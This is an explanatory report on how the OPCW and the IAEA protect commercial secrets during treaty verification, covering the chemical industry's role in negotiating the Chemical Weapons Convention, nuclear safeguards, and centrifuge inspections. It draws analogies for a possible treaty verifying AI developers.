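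The OPCW sends many of these documents through its Secure Information Exchange system (SIX), which began in 2014 as an alternative to the diplomatic bag. A state can name up to four people to use it. They encrypt each file before sending it, and the system logs everything they do. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) widened what the OPCW can send out this way to documents of every class, including information from states that have not registered for the system. A government that prefers paper therefore can't keep its companies' data off the system.

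The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026) reports that 69 of the 193 States Parties had registered for the system (SIX) by 21 April 2026, with 137 active users between them. The OPCW had received 72 annual declarations on activities in 2025, 42 of them through SIX. During 2025 it used SIX to send redacted declarations to 35 states. More states may have received them, since governments can also collect documents in person.

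States that use paper have to follow a strict procedure. In 2008 the OPCW required an accredited representative to make an appointment and deliver confidential documents by hand to a particular room at its headquarters, where two employees checked the representative's identity card. It asked states not to send classified material by ordinary email, post, courier or fax.

States classify most of what they send. Of the 2,588 documents that the OPCW had received through SIX since 2014, 13.8 percent were unclassified, down from 14.8 percent of the 2,338 it had received a year earlier. These figures imply that only about 11 of the 250 documents received in between, or 4 percent, were unclassified. Much of the information in the classified documents may not have been sensitive, because a document takes the class of its most sensitive part, and a single Restricted figure is enough to make a whole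 declaration Restricted.

### Protection during inspections

Inspectors see equipment that no declaration describes. The Confidentiality Annex allows the inspected state to take any measures it considers necessary to protect secrets, provided it still demonstrates compliance. The state can tell inspectors which equipment, documents or areas are sensitive and unrelated to their task, and inspectors must consider its proposals for protecting them at any stage of the visit.

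For Schedule 2 sites, the state and the OPCW usually negotiate a facility agreement that sets out which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may see, how they take samples and which documents stay at the plant. They must conclude it within 90 days of the first inspection unless both think it unnecessary. Schedule 3 sites have such an agreement only if the state asks for one. The company isn't a party to the agreement, but its representatives take part in the talks with inspectors about access and secrecy.

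Inspectors concentrate on the plant that makes the declared chemical. They may examine the places where raw materials arrive, the pipes to and from the reaction vessels, the control equipment and the waste treatment, but the Verification Annex lists only the outside of the vessels themselves. A visit lasts up to 96 hours at a Schedule 2 site and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site unless both sides agree to extend it. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors need the state's agreement to see records.

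If inspectors want to enter another part of a Schedule 2 site, the facility agreement determines what they may see. If there is no agreement, managed access applies. Inspectors and the inspected state agree on limits, such as covering equipment or restricting routes, that protect secrets while letting the state show that it is complying. Managed access also applies to challenge inspections, which a state can request anywhere in another state that it suspects of a violation. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees. This would give a possible rival a direct view of the site, so the Policy makes the requesting state responsible for ensuring that the observer keeps information confidential and requires it to have penalties for leaks.

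Samples could reveal more than anything the inspectors see. A full analysis might identify a catalyst or an unpatented intermediate product, which a competitor could use to reconstruct the process. Inspectors therefore analyse samples only to check for scheduled chemicals that the state has not declared, so the result for a compliant company is only that none were found.

This protection is weaker if a sample leaves the site, because a laboratory could run other tests on it. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors may send a sample away only to resolve an ambiguity, and only if the state agrees. The OPCW requires outside laboratories to sign secrecy agreements, and it must tell the state when a laboratory has destroyed or returned the sample.

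The Policy even counts chemicals on filters, equipment and clothing as information, since someone could analyse them later. Inspectors may have to clean their instruments, change clothes or leave personal belongings outside a sensitive area. If nothing else works, they may have to leave the equipment behind. These precautions must not delay or obstruct the inspection.

At the end of an inspection, the inspectors give the state copies of the material they want to take away. Confidential information that isn't among the copies can't leave the site without the state's consent. But if the inspectors still consider a fact relevant to compliance after full consultations, they may include it in their preliminary findings over the state's objection. They must then protect it at whatever level the state prescribes. The OPCW can also put the information into a less sensitive form before it sends the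 report to anyone else.

### What happens after a breach

The OPCW defines a breach of confidentiality as any unauthorised disclosure of its information, whatever the intention or the consequences. Employees can also violate the rules without a leak, for example by leaving a file where an unauthorised person could easily read it.

The Director-General must open an investigation when there is enough evidence of a breach of confidentiality or when a State Party alleges one. A company cannot trigger an investigation itself, so if it finds its secret process described in a competitor's brochure, it must persuade its government to complain. The government can then nominate company representatives for the investigators to consult. This may be essential, because the company is best placed to recognise its own secret and estimate the damage.

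The investigation starts with a preliminary review. If the evidence points to a serving employee, the Director-General can immediately restrict that person's access, withhold pay or, in a serious case, suspend them. If the investigation takes more than three months, everyone involved except the people under suspicion gets a progress report. The accused and any state that complained get the full final report, while other States Parties can ask for a version without the confidential details.

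Penalties for serving staff follow the OPCW's employment rules. For a former employee, the Director-General can issue a written censure, ban them from working for the organisation again or take away benefits such as payments from its provident fund. These penalties may not deter someone whom a competitor has paid well.

Criminal prosecution is harder because OPCW staff have legal immunity for their official work, and former staff may keep it for what they did while employed. The Director-General can waive this immunity only if an individual was responsible for a serious breach that caused damage. A national court must then have jurisdiction over the case. The OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff.

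The OPCW has less power if a government leaked the information. The Director-General can ask how the government handled the data and take the matter to the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states. The government is supposed to help with the investigation and take legal action at home. But the Policy lets it decide which measures are necessary, so a state that leaked a rival's process on purpose would in effect be responsible for punishing itself.

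The Confidentiality Commission can hear disputes between a state and the OPCW, and disputes between two states if both agree. States nominate its 20 members, four from each of the organisation's five regions, for their expertise in fields such as the chemical industry, data security or international law. The commission tries mediation first. If that fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can impose a binding settlement only between two states that have both consented to arbitration.

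The commission's members meet every year and practise with invented cases. The 2024 scenario covered conciliation and arbitration, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024). A company whose secret has leaked can't bring a case before the commission, even if its own government refuses to act.

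## How did the chemical industry win its confidentiality rules?

The chemical industry supported the Convention early and helped to draft it, and as a result many of the rules on declarations and inspections exist for companies' benefit. A company still cannot classify its own data, start an investigation or bring a case under the Convention.

### From opposition to support

In the First World War, part of the US chemical industry produced chemical weapons. It then lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war, and the United States did not join for fifty years. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Vietnam War changed the companies' attitude. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced them that military work could badly damage their reputation.

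In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association began supporting negotiations for a worldwide ban. Its roughly 180 members owned more than 90 percent of US production capacity. The association's board made this support formal policy in October 1987, and senior executives from ten large companies formed a group that met regularly with US officials.

One explanation for the change is that companies accept costly rules if doing so repairs a bad reputation and protects long-run profits. The dates fit this explanation. In 1984 seven makers of Agent Orange, including Monsanto and Dow, settled a lawsuit by Vietnam veterans, and that December a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The environmental campaign group EWG estimates that the association spent $185 million, adjusted for inflation, on shaping public opinion between 1952 and 1996. But much of that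 period came before the industry supported a ban, so the spending shows only that companies cared about their image.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons why the companies cooperated. They cared about their reputation, they had stopped making chemical weapons and so would lose no sales from a ban, and they preferred to influence the treaty while governments were still negotiating it. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) puts more weight on world politics. It argues that the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war and better relations between the superpowers gave the talks new momentum, and that the Western associations then began to cooperate. That may explain why the industry became more active in the late 1980s, but not why the US association began cooperating in 1978, two years before the war.

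Concern for their reputation may explain why chemical companies publicly supported the ban, but fear of a badly written treaty more likely explains the years of technical work that followed. A company that wanted only good publicity could have issued a statement and left the drafting to diplomats. Having endorsed the ban, the companies could hardly campaign against it, but they could still bargain over confidentiality. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment predicted that they would not openly oppose ratification, but would try to protect their interests in the US implementing law and in the detailed rules that governments were negotiating in The Hague.

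### Geneva, Canberra and the offer of June 1991

Industry representatives met regularly with the negotiators in Geneva, and companies talked with their own governments. In September 1989 some 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended a conference hosted by Australia in Canberra, including representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe pledged to work with governments for a global ban. According to Greco, many also offered to monitor and regulate themselves to prepare for it.

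After Canberra, an international industry forum met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators, and its experts helped shape the procedures for inspecting commercial plants. Will Carpenter, a former Monsanto executive who chaired the US association's working group, later said that the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality". He had been less confident in January 1989, when he told a scientific meeting that "a good treaty means significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Eight years later, Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, quoted that remark to the association in a hearing printed as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

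In June 1991 the associations asked for more inspections, even though the industry was worried about its secrets. The draft treaty concentrated on plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The associations proposed that every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their precursors be subject to random inspection. In return they wanted procedures that let companies protect their business. Under this proposal, any one plant would have a low chance of being inspected, competitors in other countries would share the burden, and governments would find it harder to hide weapons production in ordinary factories.

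The negotiators widened the inspections considerably, though less than the industry had suggested. The US government liked the industry's proposal at first, but then realised it would open some sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower rule because they feared for their young chemical industries.

The Office of Technology Assessment noted that US negotiators often talked about companies' secrets, but that protecting military secrets was a much greater problem in the talks. Governments therefore had their own reasons to want controlled access and careful handling of data, which makes it harder to say how much of the treaty's secrecy the industry won by itself. Where the industry's wishes conflicted with military secrecy, as they did over the wider inspections, the industry got only part of what it wanted.

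### What the industry asked for and what it got

The US association wanted declarations to contain as little sensitive information as possible, and preferred broad production ranges to exact figures. It feared that competitors would obtain the reported information through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives foreigners the same right as Americans to request US government records. The industry also wanted a simple way to claim compensation for leaked secrets without a lawsuit.

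| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Broad ranges instead of exact production figures | Granted for Schedule 3 and unscheduled chemicals, but not for Schedule 2 or national totals |
| As little data as possible | The OPCW may require only the minimum it needs |
| Special rules for stored data | The Confidentiality Annex |
| Limits on chemical analysis | Inspectors test only for scheduled chemicals, normally at the plant |
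| Inspections of many more plants worldwide | Granted in part |
| A clear freedom-of-information exemption | Granted in US law in 1998, with exceptions |
| Simple compensation for leaked secrets | Not in the treaty; left to national law |

The industry was most successful when its requests did little to hinder inspectors, so it could declare ranges for Schedule 3 plants but not for Schedule 2 plants, where inspectors need exact figures.

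Congress passed the freedom-of-information exemption as part of the treaty's implementing law, now in the U.S. Code. Compensation was a harder request because someone would have to pay. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that a low standard of proof would make the government pay for every stolen trade secret, even if the theft had nothing to do with the treaty, while under a high standard no company would ever be paid.

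### How much could an inspector steal?

The industry's evidence for its requests included some it had paid for. The association had commissioned the 1992 study by SRI International, a research company, of how rivals exploit compliance reports. The study helps explain why the association wanted less data collected, as well as better protection for it. If a competitor can work out a process from pieces of information that are not individually trade secrets, a rule that protects only trade secrets will not cover those pieces. The association had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Office of Technology Assessment took it seriously. The office thought that US regulators generally protected company data effectively but that some still leaked.

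The 1992 survey of industrial espionage, run under the auspices of the American Society for Industrial Security, went to 5,000 companies in many industries. About 5 percent, or 246, answered. Among the 11 chemical firms, 73 percent reported attempts to take their secrets, compared with 49 percent of all respondents. The chemical firms put the cost of six of their 21 incidents at $86.25 million, an average of about $14 million each, but they gave no figure for the other 15 and did not explain how they had calculated the losses. Thieves most often took customer lists, prices and details of manufacturing processes.

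The survey is limited by its small sample. It also predates any treaty inspection, so it shows that people wanted to steal chemical secrets but not whether inspectors would.

A trial inspection at Monsanto's plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested the question more directly. The inspection team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know how the plant operated and whose task was to spy on it. He worked out enough about the production process from the equipment and plant records to save a competitor significant development time and money.

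The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a possible worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties to distract him from spying for two and a half days and was supervised less closely than his colleagues. The length of the visit was realistic, since the final treaty lets inspectors stay at a Schedule 2 site for up to 96 hours. But a company can supervise real inspectors more closely by training its managers to escort them and keep them away from unrelated equipment. The engineer's background may have helped him recognise Monsanto's usual methods, though a competitor who made the same product would have known better what to look for. This single visit shows that a skilled observer can learn a lot without stealing a document, but not how often real inspectors would succeed.

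In an earlier trial inspection, the host company had dealt with part of the problem by putting a locked container at the plant for drawings and documents that inspectors would need on later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches for their report, but no confidential drawings or descriptions of operating procedures. The Convention allows the same arrangement.

The Office of Technology Assessment still expected the treaty to add only slightly to espionage, partly because inspectors would be hard to use as spies. To steal a particular process, a foreign company would need to recruit an inspector, hope that the OPCW sent him to the right plant, and tell him what to look for.

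However, this was a forecast for the industry as a whole. The office thought that small companies with one specialised process had the most to lose. It also worried that an initially honest inspector might come across something valuable and later sell it to a former employer. Nobody would need to recruit that inspector in advance, so part of the argument that stealing secrets would be difficult would not apply.

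### The Senate fight of 1997

President Clinton needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate to ratify the Convention. In September 1996 his administration withdrew the Convention on the day of a scheduled vote, as Helms recalled in the Congressional Record. When the Senate took it up again in April 1997, it was weeks from taking effect.

By then the association had another reason to support the treaty. The Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The United States had insisted on these restrictions to pressure hostile governments, but they would apply to American exporters if the Senate refused to ratify. The association estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk, according to the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. That was about 1 percent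 of the industry's $60 billion in exports. The association's president, Fred Webber, offered the treaty "unconditional support" in a letter quoted in *Business backs the CWC*.

Opponents argued that Webber spoke for big companies. Helms told the committee that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. Former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld had argued the week before that large firms can cope with regulation and may benefit from it, because it keeps smaller competitors out. The administration estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 plants, over 90 percent of which would only have to report their location and a production range. Webber said that a third of his members had annual sales below $100 million.

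The publisher Steve Forbes testified that the treaty would hand over American secrets "on a silver platter". Wayne Spears, who owned a company that made plastic pipe fittings, said he did not let even his machine suppliers into his plants. Senator Joseph Biden replied that Spears's company would not face inspection. That was true of routine inspections, but a challenge inspection can take place anywhere.

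Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees, made a more precise objection. He supported the aim of the treaty and did not think the declaration would be much of a burden. He worried that an inspector would learn a reactor's temperature and pressure, the catalyst, the ingredients, the reaction time and the purification method. For a bulk chemical such as ethylene, he explained, a competitor can buy this know-how or find it in published literature. Producers of bulk chemicals compete on the size of their plants, their location and the cost of raw materials. Dixie made small batches of specialty chemicals with methods it had developed itself and would not license. If a rival learned them, the company would lose its main advantage.

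Dixie made none of the scheduled chemicals. It came under the treaty because of the rules for other organic chemicals, which were probably influenced by the industry's 1991 proposal. Large companies had offered wider inspections in exchange for better protection of confidential information, and some of the burden fell on small specialty firms with more secrets to protect. The risk to any one of these firms was small. A Commerce Department official said that plants like Dixie's would have no routine inspections for at least three years, and Biden expected at most 20 inspections a year after that, or about 1 percent of the plants in this group.

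Kathleen Bailey, a former arms control official who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, presented experimental evidence. In a trial at one chemical plant, investigators could detect the production of a batch at least three weeks after it ended. At another, soil and water samples from outside the buildings revealed the product, intermediate chemicals and some details of the process. Bailey also reported that cleaning did not remove every trace of a sample from the instrument used to analyse it, so someone could examine the residue later. A company could prevent this by buying the exposed parts for about $15,000 per inspection, far less than the $200,000 to $300,000 that Sterling Chemicals, another Texas firm, expected to spend on preparing for and managing an inspection. But Bailey saw no practical way to stop an inspector from secretly collecting a sample by wiping a surface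 with a handkerchief.

The Commerce official, William Reinsch, answered that trained escorts and managed access would protect the company. Bailey replied that controlling access to a building would not help if the samples came from the ground outside. Her evidence showed that a dishonest inspector could learn something valuable, but not how likely one was to try.

The industry was less united than its association suggested. Sterling's president wrote to the committee that it was unacceptable to give foreign inspectors almost unlimited access to the company's processes. According to Webber, Sterling's vice chairman had, the day before the hearing, signed the association's letter supporting the treaty.

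### The conditions the Senate attached

On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Several of the conditions protected companies more than the treaty did.

One US condition prohibits the transfer of samples from the United States to a foreign laboratory. This removes much of the risk that someone abroad will run extra tests on them, but it makes the OPCW depend on laboratories in the country it is inspecting. If every state adopted the same rule, a government that cheated could insist that its samples be analysed at home. Another condition requires US officials to obtain a search warrant if a company refuses an inspection.

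The U.S. Senate (1997) also set a penalty for leaks. If the president finds persuasive evidence that an OPCW employee deliberately disclosed an American company's secret and caused it financial loss, he must notify Congress. If the OPCW then doesn't waive the employee's immunity within about nine months, the United States must withhold half its annual contribution until the OPCW does so or the company is satisfied. The Office of Technology Assessment had expected the United States to pay about a quarter of the OPCW's budget, so the organisation could lose about an eighth of its income. This gives the OPCW a strong reason to cooperate after a proven leak, but the penalty doesn't cover careless leaks, and deliberate ones are hard to prove.

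Another condition required the OPCW to have an independent oversight office that would check every year whether the organization stored confidential information securely. These checks may help companies more than the threat to withhold money, because an audit can find a weakness before anyone exploits it.

The Senate rejected a ban on all inspectors from countries that supported terrorism or had violated US non-proliferation law. A speech in the Congressional Record (1997) argued that the United States could already refuse any individual inspector, and that other countries would probably retaliate against a ban by refusing all American inspectors. It added that the ban would not have kept out a known spy from a friendly country. The ban was one of five conditions that the treaty's supporters most wanted to remove, and the Senate rejected all five.

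### Why the drug industry took the other side

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its member states began negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the negotiations collapsed. The US delegation argued that the protocol would endanger confidential business information and national security without catching countries that cheated.

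The main association of US drug companies, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, had opposed routine visits to its members' plants but was more willing to accept inspections prompted by a specific accusation. According to the White House working group, the association had supported ratification of the chemical treaty four years earlier.

The drug companies had much less to lose from the chemical treaty, which was mainly about other firms' plants, than from the biological protocol, which would have made their own plants an important target. They also invested far more in each product. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a new drug in the 1980s took an average of 12 years and $194 million to develop, compared with 10 years and $25 million for a new pesticide. And some drugs come from specially developed microbes. A thief can grow more of a stolen microbe,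 so even a tiny sample may give a competitor much of what it needs.

Drug companies accepted some foreign inspectors. Some US makers of sterile medicines let British regulators visit their plants with one to two months' notice, and the regulator needed their permission to release any information. The companies agreed to these visits, and paid for them, because they could not otherwise sell in the United Kingdom, whereas the biological protocol offered no comparable reward.

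The drug industry was only part of the reason the protocol failed. The US government also wanted to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons, and it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons programme from ordinary biology by visiting a site. An industry endorsement might not have changed its mind, but supporters of the protocol had nothing like the chemical association's letter to show hesitant politicians.

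### What carries over to AI developers

The most important difference is that an AI treaty that limited training would restrict the developers' main business. The chemical weapons ban left companies' normal products alone, because they had stopped making weapons. AI developers would therefore have more reason to oppose a treaty, and better confidentiality rules would not compensate them for models they could not build. A treaty that only monitored training would be closer to the chemical case, because developers could support its purpose and bargain over the details.

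Negotiations would be easier to organise with frontier AI developers because there are so few of them. Governments could invite them all to one meeting, while the chemical talks involved trade associations that could not speak for every member. But each developer would have more influence. The chemical treaty could survive the objections of Sterling or Dixie, whereas an AI treaty might not survive the opposition of a company that trains a large share of the world's most advanced models. Smaller developers and firms that rent out computing power might complain, as the small chemical companies did, that the largest firms had negotiated rules which only they could afford.

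Johnson's distinction between bulk and specialty chemicals is also useful for AI. Like a bulk producer, a frontier developer needs enormous, expensive facilities that a rival can't copy from a document. But its training methods are more like Dixie's recipes, and its weights are like a drug company's microbes, since a thief who copies them has the working product. So developers could probably accept declarations about chips and total compute on terms similar to the chemical industry's. For code, data and weights, they have at least as much reason to resist as the drug companies had.

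Some of the chemical industry's incentives could also apply to AI developers. If an AI treaty restricted the sale of advanced chips to countries outside it, developers in those countries would have a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Developers might also ask for wide coverage, as the chemical associations did in 1991, so that their foreign competitors would have to reveal as much as they do.

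Trial inspections would be easy to adapt to AI. A government could give an engineer from one developer a mock declaration by another and ask what the engineer could learn from it. Repeating the test with rounded figures or missing fields would show which details were most revealing, which the single visit to Luling could not do. The tests would be most useful while negotiators could still change the rules. The report on Luling appeared in August 1991, a year before negotiators finished the Convention.

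## How does nuclear safeguards secrecy work?

The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps nearly everything it learns about a nuclear plant to itself. Other governments normally get only the agency's conclusions, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention they get redacted copies of each other's declarations. The nuclear rules are strict partly because governments wrote them after an argument about industrial espionage.

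### The espionage argument of the 1960s

While governments were negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West Germany and Japan were building nuclear industries and hoped to export reactors and fuel. They feared that inspectors would pass new designs to competitors in nuclear-armed countries such as the United States and Britain, whose own plants would stay closed to inspection. West Germany also worried about inspectors from the Soviet bloc.

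On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in the United States except those with direct significance for national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later, but the Soviet Union made none at the time.

The American offer addressed the complaint about unequal treatment, since American companies could now expect inspectors too, but it did not make leaks less likely. The US agreement with the agency took effect only in December 1980, after both West Germany and Japan had ratified the treaty. The agency chooses from a list of eligible plants and has inspected only a few at a time, because a country that already has nuclear weapons has little reason to divert material from a power station. Most American companies have therefore had far less contact with inspectors than their German and Japanese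 competitors.

Both countries probably had other reasons to object besides espionage. West Germany wanted to keep the inspectors of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, who already checked its plants. Both countries also resented a treaty that gave them fewer rights than the nuclear powers. But the changes negotiators made to the safeguards rules show that they took the fear of espionage seriously.

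### How the rules became stricter

The IAEA's founding Statute, in force since 1957, already bound its staff to secrecy. As Greco notes, they may not take instructions from anyone outside the agency or disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. But according to Rockwood's *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013), the Statute also provides for inspectors to have access at all times to all the places, data and people they need to account for nuclear material. These powers apply only in a state that has consented to safeguards, usually by signing an agreement with the agency, so states could bargain over them.

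The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agency's 1965 safeguards system, INFCIRC/66. Paragraph 13 requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". An employee who learns such a secret may tell only the Director General and colleagues whom the Director General has authorised to know it. West Germany and Japan therefore had a promise of secrecy before the treaty existed, but no limit on how much inspectors would see.

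They got one in INFCIRC/153, which a committee of the agency's member states negotiated in 1970 and 1971 as the model for safeguards agreements under the treaty.

| Subject | 1965 system (INFCIRC/66) | Treaty model (INFCIRC/153) |
|---|---|---|
| Design data | The state submits the minimum needed | The same, but inspectors must be willing to read the most sensitive data on the state's premises |
| Routine access | At all times for the largest reactors | Only to agreed points in the plant and to its records |
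| Process steps that contain trade secrets | No special rule | The state can ask for a separate accounting area around them |
| Publishing summaries | The agency's Board decides | The Board decides, and the states concerned must agree |
| Publishing further details | The Board decides, and the states concerned must agree | No provision |

The agreed points, called strategic points, are places where inspectors can measure nuclear material or watch it pass. Together they should give the agency all the information it needs. Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany had promoted them as a way to check the flow of material with instruments, without letting inspectors wander through the plant.

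A separate accounting area lets inspectors check whether uranium is missing from a secret process step by taking measurements at its boundary, without knowing what happens inside. Suppose the step contains 100 kg of uranium at the start of the year. During the year 500 kg goes in and 480 kg comes out, so 120 kg should be left. If the company then empties the equipment and inspectors weigh 119.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. The method does not detect undeclared uranium that the company secretly brings in, processes and takes out by another route, because the declared figures still balance.

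Paragraph 8 protects documents in a similar way. The agency may require only the minimum information it needs, and if a state considers some of a plant's design information particularly sensitive, inspectors must be prepared to examine it on the state's premises. The state doesn't have to send this information to the agency as long as inspectors can easily consult it again. It normally stays at the plant under the agency's seal, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). If the seal is intact on the next visit, inspectors can be fairly sure that nobody has replaced a drawing.

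The state can also refuse individual inspectors. The Director General must give the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, qualifications and grade, and may appoint only people the state has accepted. West Germany, for example, could turn down an inspector from the Soviet bloc. If a state refuses so many people that it impedes inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. The right of refusal does not cover the analysts in Vienna who read the inspectors' reports, and the OPCW's rules have the same gap for office staff.

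### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Safeguards had focused on the material that states declared. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing agreements.

The protocol requires much more information of commercial interest. A state must describe every building on a nuclear site and provide a map. It must also report certain research that involves no nuclear material, the scale of some manufacturing work, and approved plans for developing its nuclear industry over the next ten years. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with only two hours' notice if they are already at the site.

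In return, Article 7 gives states a right to managed access, which limits what inspectors can access. A state can ask for these limits to protect commercially sensitive information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to stop the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", meaning knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. It can tell the agency in advance where it may want them. Inspectors must still be able to get credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

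Article 7 names commercial secrets and weapons knowledge separately, so it covers information whose release would harm the public even if its owner lost nothing. An AI treaty would need the same distinction for old checkpoints, which could be dangerous to release even after they lose their commercial value.

Article 15 requires the agency to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure. The regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions of employment that protect it, and procedures for suspected breaches. The Board approves these rules and reviews them periodically. The chemical treaty puts many of the equivalent rules in an annex that binds every State Party. The nuclear rules are easier to update when technology changes, but companies have less certainty about what they will be in ten years.

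### Who learns what

Paragraph 5 of the treaty model bars the agency from giving information it obtains through safeguards to any state, organisation or person, with a few exceptions.

| Recipient | What it may receive |
|---|---|
| The inspected state | Results of inspections and the agency's conclusions for each accounting area |
| The company | Nothing directly; its government may pass on the results |
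| Agency staff | Specific information they need for their safeguards duties |
| The Board of Governors | Specific information about safeguards in a state, as far as the agency needs to share it to do its job |
| The public and other governments | Summaries about nuclear material, if the Board decides to publish them and the states concerned agree |

The exception for the Board matters most, because its members are 35 governments, some of which have their own nuclear companies. Paragraph 5 doesn't bar the Board from receiving trade secrets. If the agency could not explain a suspected diversion without describing part of a secret process, it could give the Board that description. But the Board has no general right to browse plant files, since the agency can share specific information only to the extent necessary.

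In an ordinary year the Board needs little of this detail, and the IAEA gives it an annual report summarising safeguards results. The Director General must also tell the Board about any special arrangement under which a state limits inspectors' access because of unusual circumstances. If the Board finds that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons, it can report the case to all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. A state under serious suspicion therefore has much less secrecy than one in good standing.

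The Additional Protocol creates another small risk of disclosure. States report exports of specified nuclear equipment to the agency, which can ask the importing state to confirm the reports. The importing government may then learn details of a sale that its own company had not told it about.

For a company, the main advantage over the chemical system is that foreign ministries in rival countries don't hold copies of its declaration, so they can't lose them. But other governments can't check the figures themselves and have to trust the agency's judgement. Greco thought in 1991 that the agency had protected confidential information well, but warned that too much secrecy could weaken confidence in a treaty. Governments would face the same choice between secrecy and openness over AI declarations, and it would be harder because the most interested readers would be the developers' main rivals.

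### The centrifuge problem

A reactor operator can usually let inspectors count fuel rods without revealing much. Gas centrifuge plants were harder to inspect because their technology was both a trade secret and dangerous if it spread. The same is true of a frontier AI model's weights and training code, so centrifuge plants are probably the closest nuclear precedent for AI.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so that the slightly heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall. Each machine separates the two only a little, so a plant connects many of them in a cascade. Most commercial plants have enriched uranium to no more than 5 percent, while bombs generally use about 90 percent, but the same machines can do both. The IAEA wrote in 1985 that an operator could enrich further by connecting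 fewer centrifuges in parallel and more in series, or by passing the product through the plant repeatedly.

Inspectors at centrifuge enrichment plants wanted to see how the pipes connected the machines, so they could check that the plant wasn't making bomb-grade uranium. The owners didn't want them to learn how the machines worked. A competitor could save years of research with a good centrifuge design, and a government could use it to make material for bombs. Designs did leak in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan took them to Pakistan, but he had access to them as an employee of a Dutch subcontractor of the centrifuge company Urenco, not as an inspector.

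Urenco was owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which had agreed in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. The operators of its Almelo plant refused to let inspectors into the cascade hall. A former IAEA negotiator recalls that inspectors could work outside the hall, but could not then give assurance that nobody was diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared (*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from PNNL, a US national laboratory). Such disputes delayed a common safeguards approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

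### The options on the table

In November 1980 six countries with centrifuge technology began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom. They were the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia.

A US contribution to the project shows how many compromises were possible. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and inspection aims for a planned plant in Ohio. They judged 84 practicable and narrowed these to ten examples for closer study. At one extreme, inspectors would carry radiation detectors through the hall. Alternatively, they could install fixed detectors that plant staff would maintain by swapping sealed parts, so inspectors would seldom need to enter.

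At the other extreme, inspectors would wait outside while plant staff carried a sealed detector around the hall. Gordon and colleagues pointed out that the inspectors would then need a way to confirm remotely where the detector was and whether the staff were using it properly. They thought this option was the most technically difficult and might not work. Its one advantage besides secrecy was that the plant would need hardly any warning, because it would have nothing to hide from inspectors who stayed outside.

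The countries could also have closed the hall to inspectors entirely and put a separate accounting area around it. The IAEA called this "perimeter control" and said it would need a complex, costly and intrusive system of seals and surveillance. The IAEA would have had to monitor the area around the hall much more closely, including every pipe and door through which someone could move undeclared uranium.

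### What inspectors could see

In early 1983 the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, in which inspectors would enter the cascade hall a few times a year at short notice. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the aim as credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information and burden the operator as little as possible.

Inside the hall, inspectors could compare the cascade's layout, and the pipes running through the hall's walls, with drawings or photographs. Depending on the plant, they could also measure radiation, take gas samples at certain points, and put seals on valves and pipe joints. They could do all this without opening a centrifuge or learning what its rotor was made of.

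*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* reports that the project recommended a "go/no-go" enrichment test for use in the cascade hall. The test shows only whether the gas passes or fails, so an inspector can confirm that a plant is not making bomb material without recording the exact enrichment at that point in the cascade.

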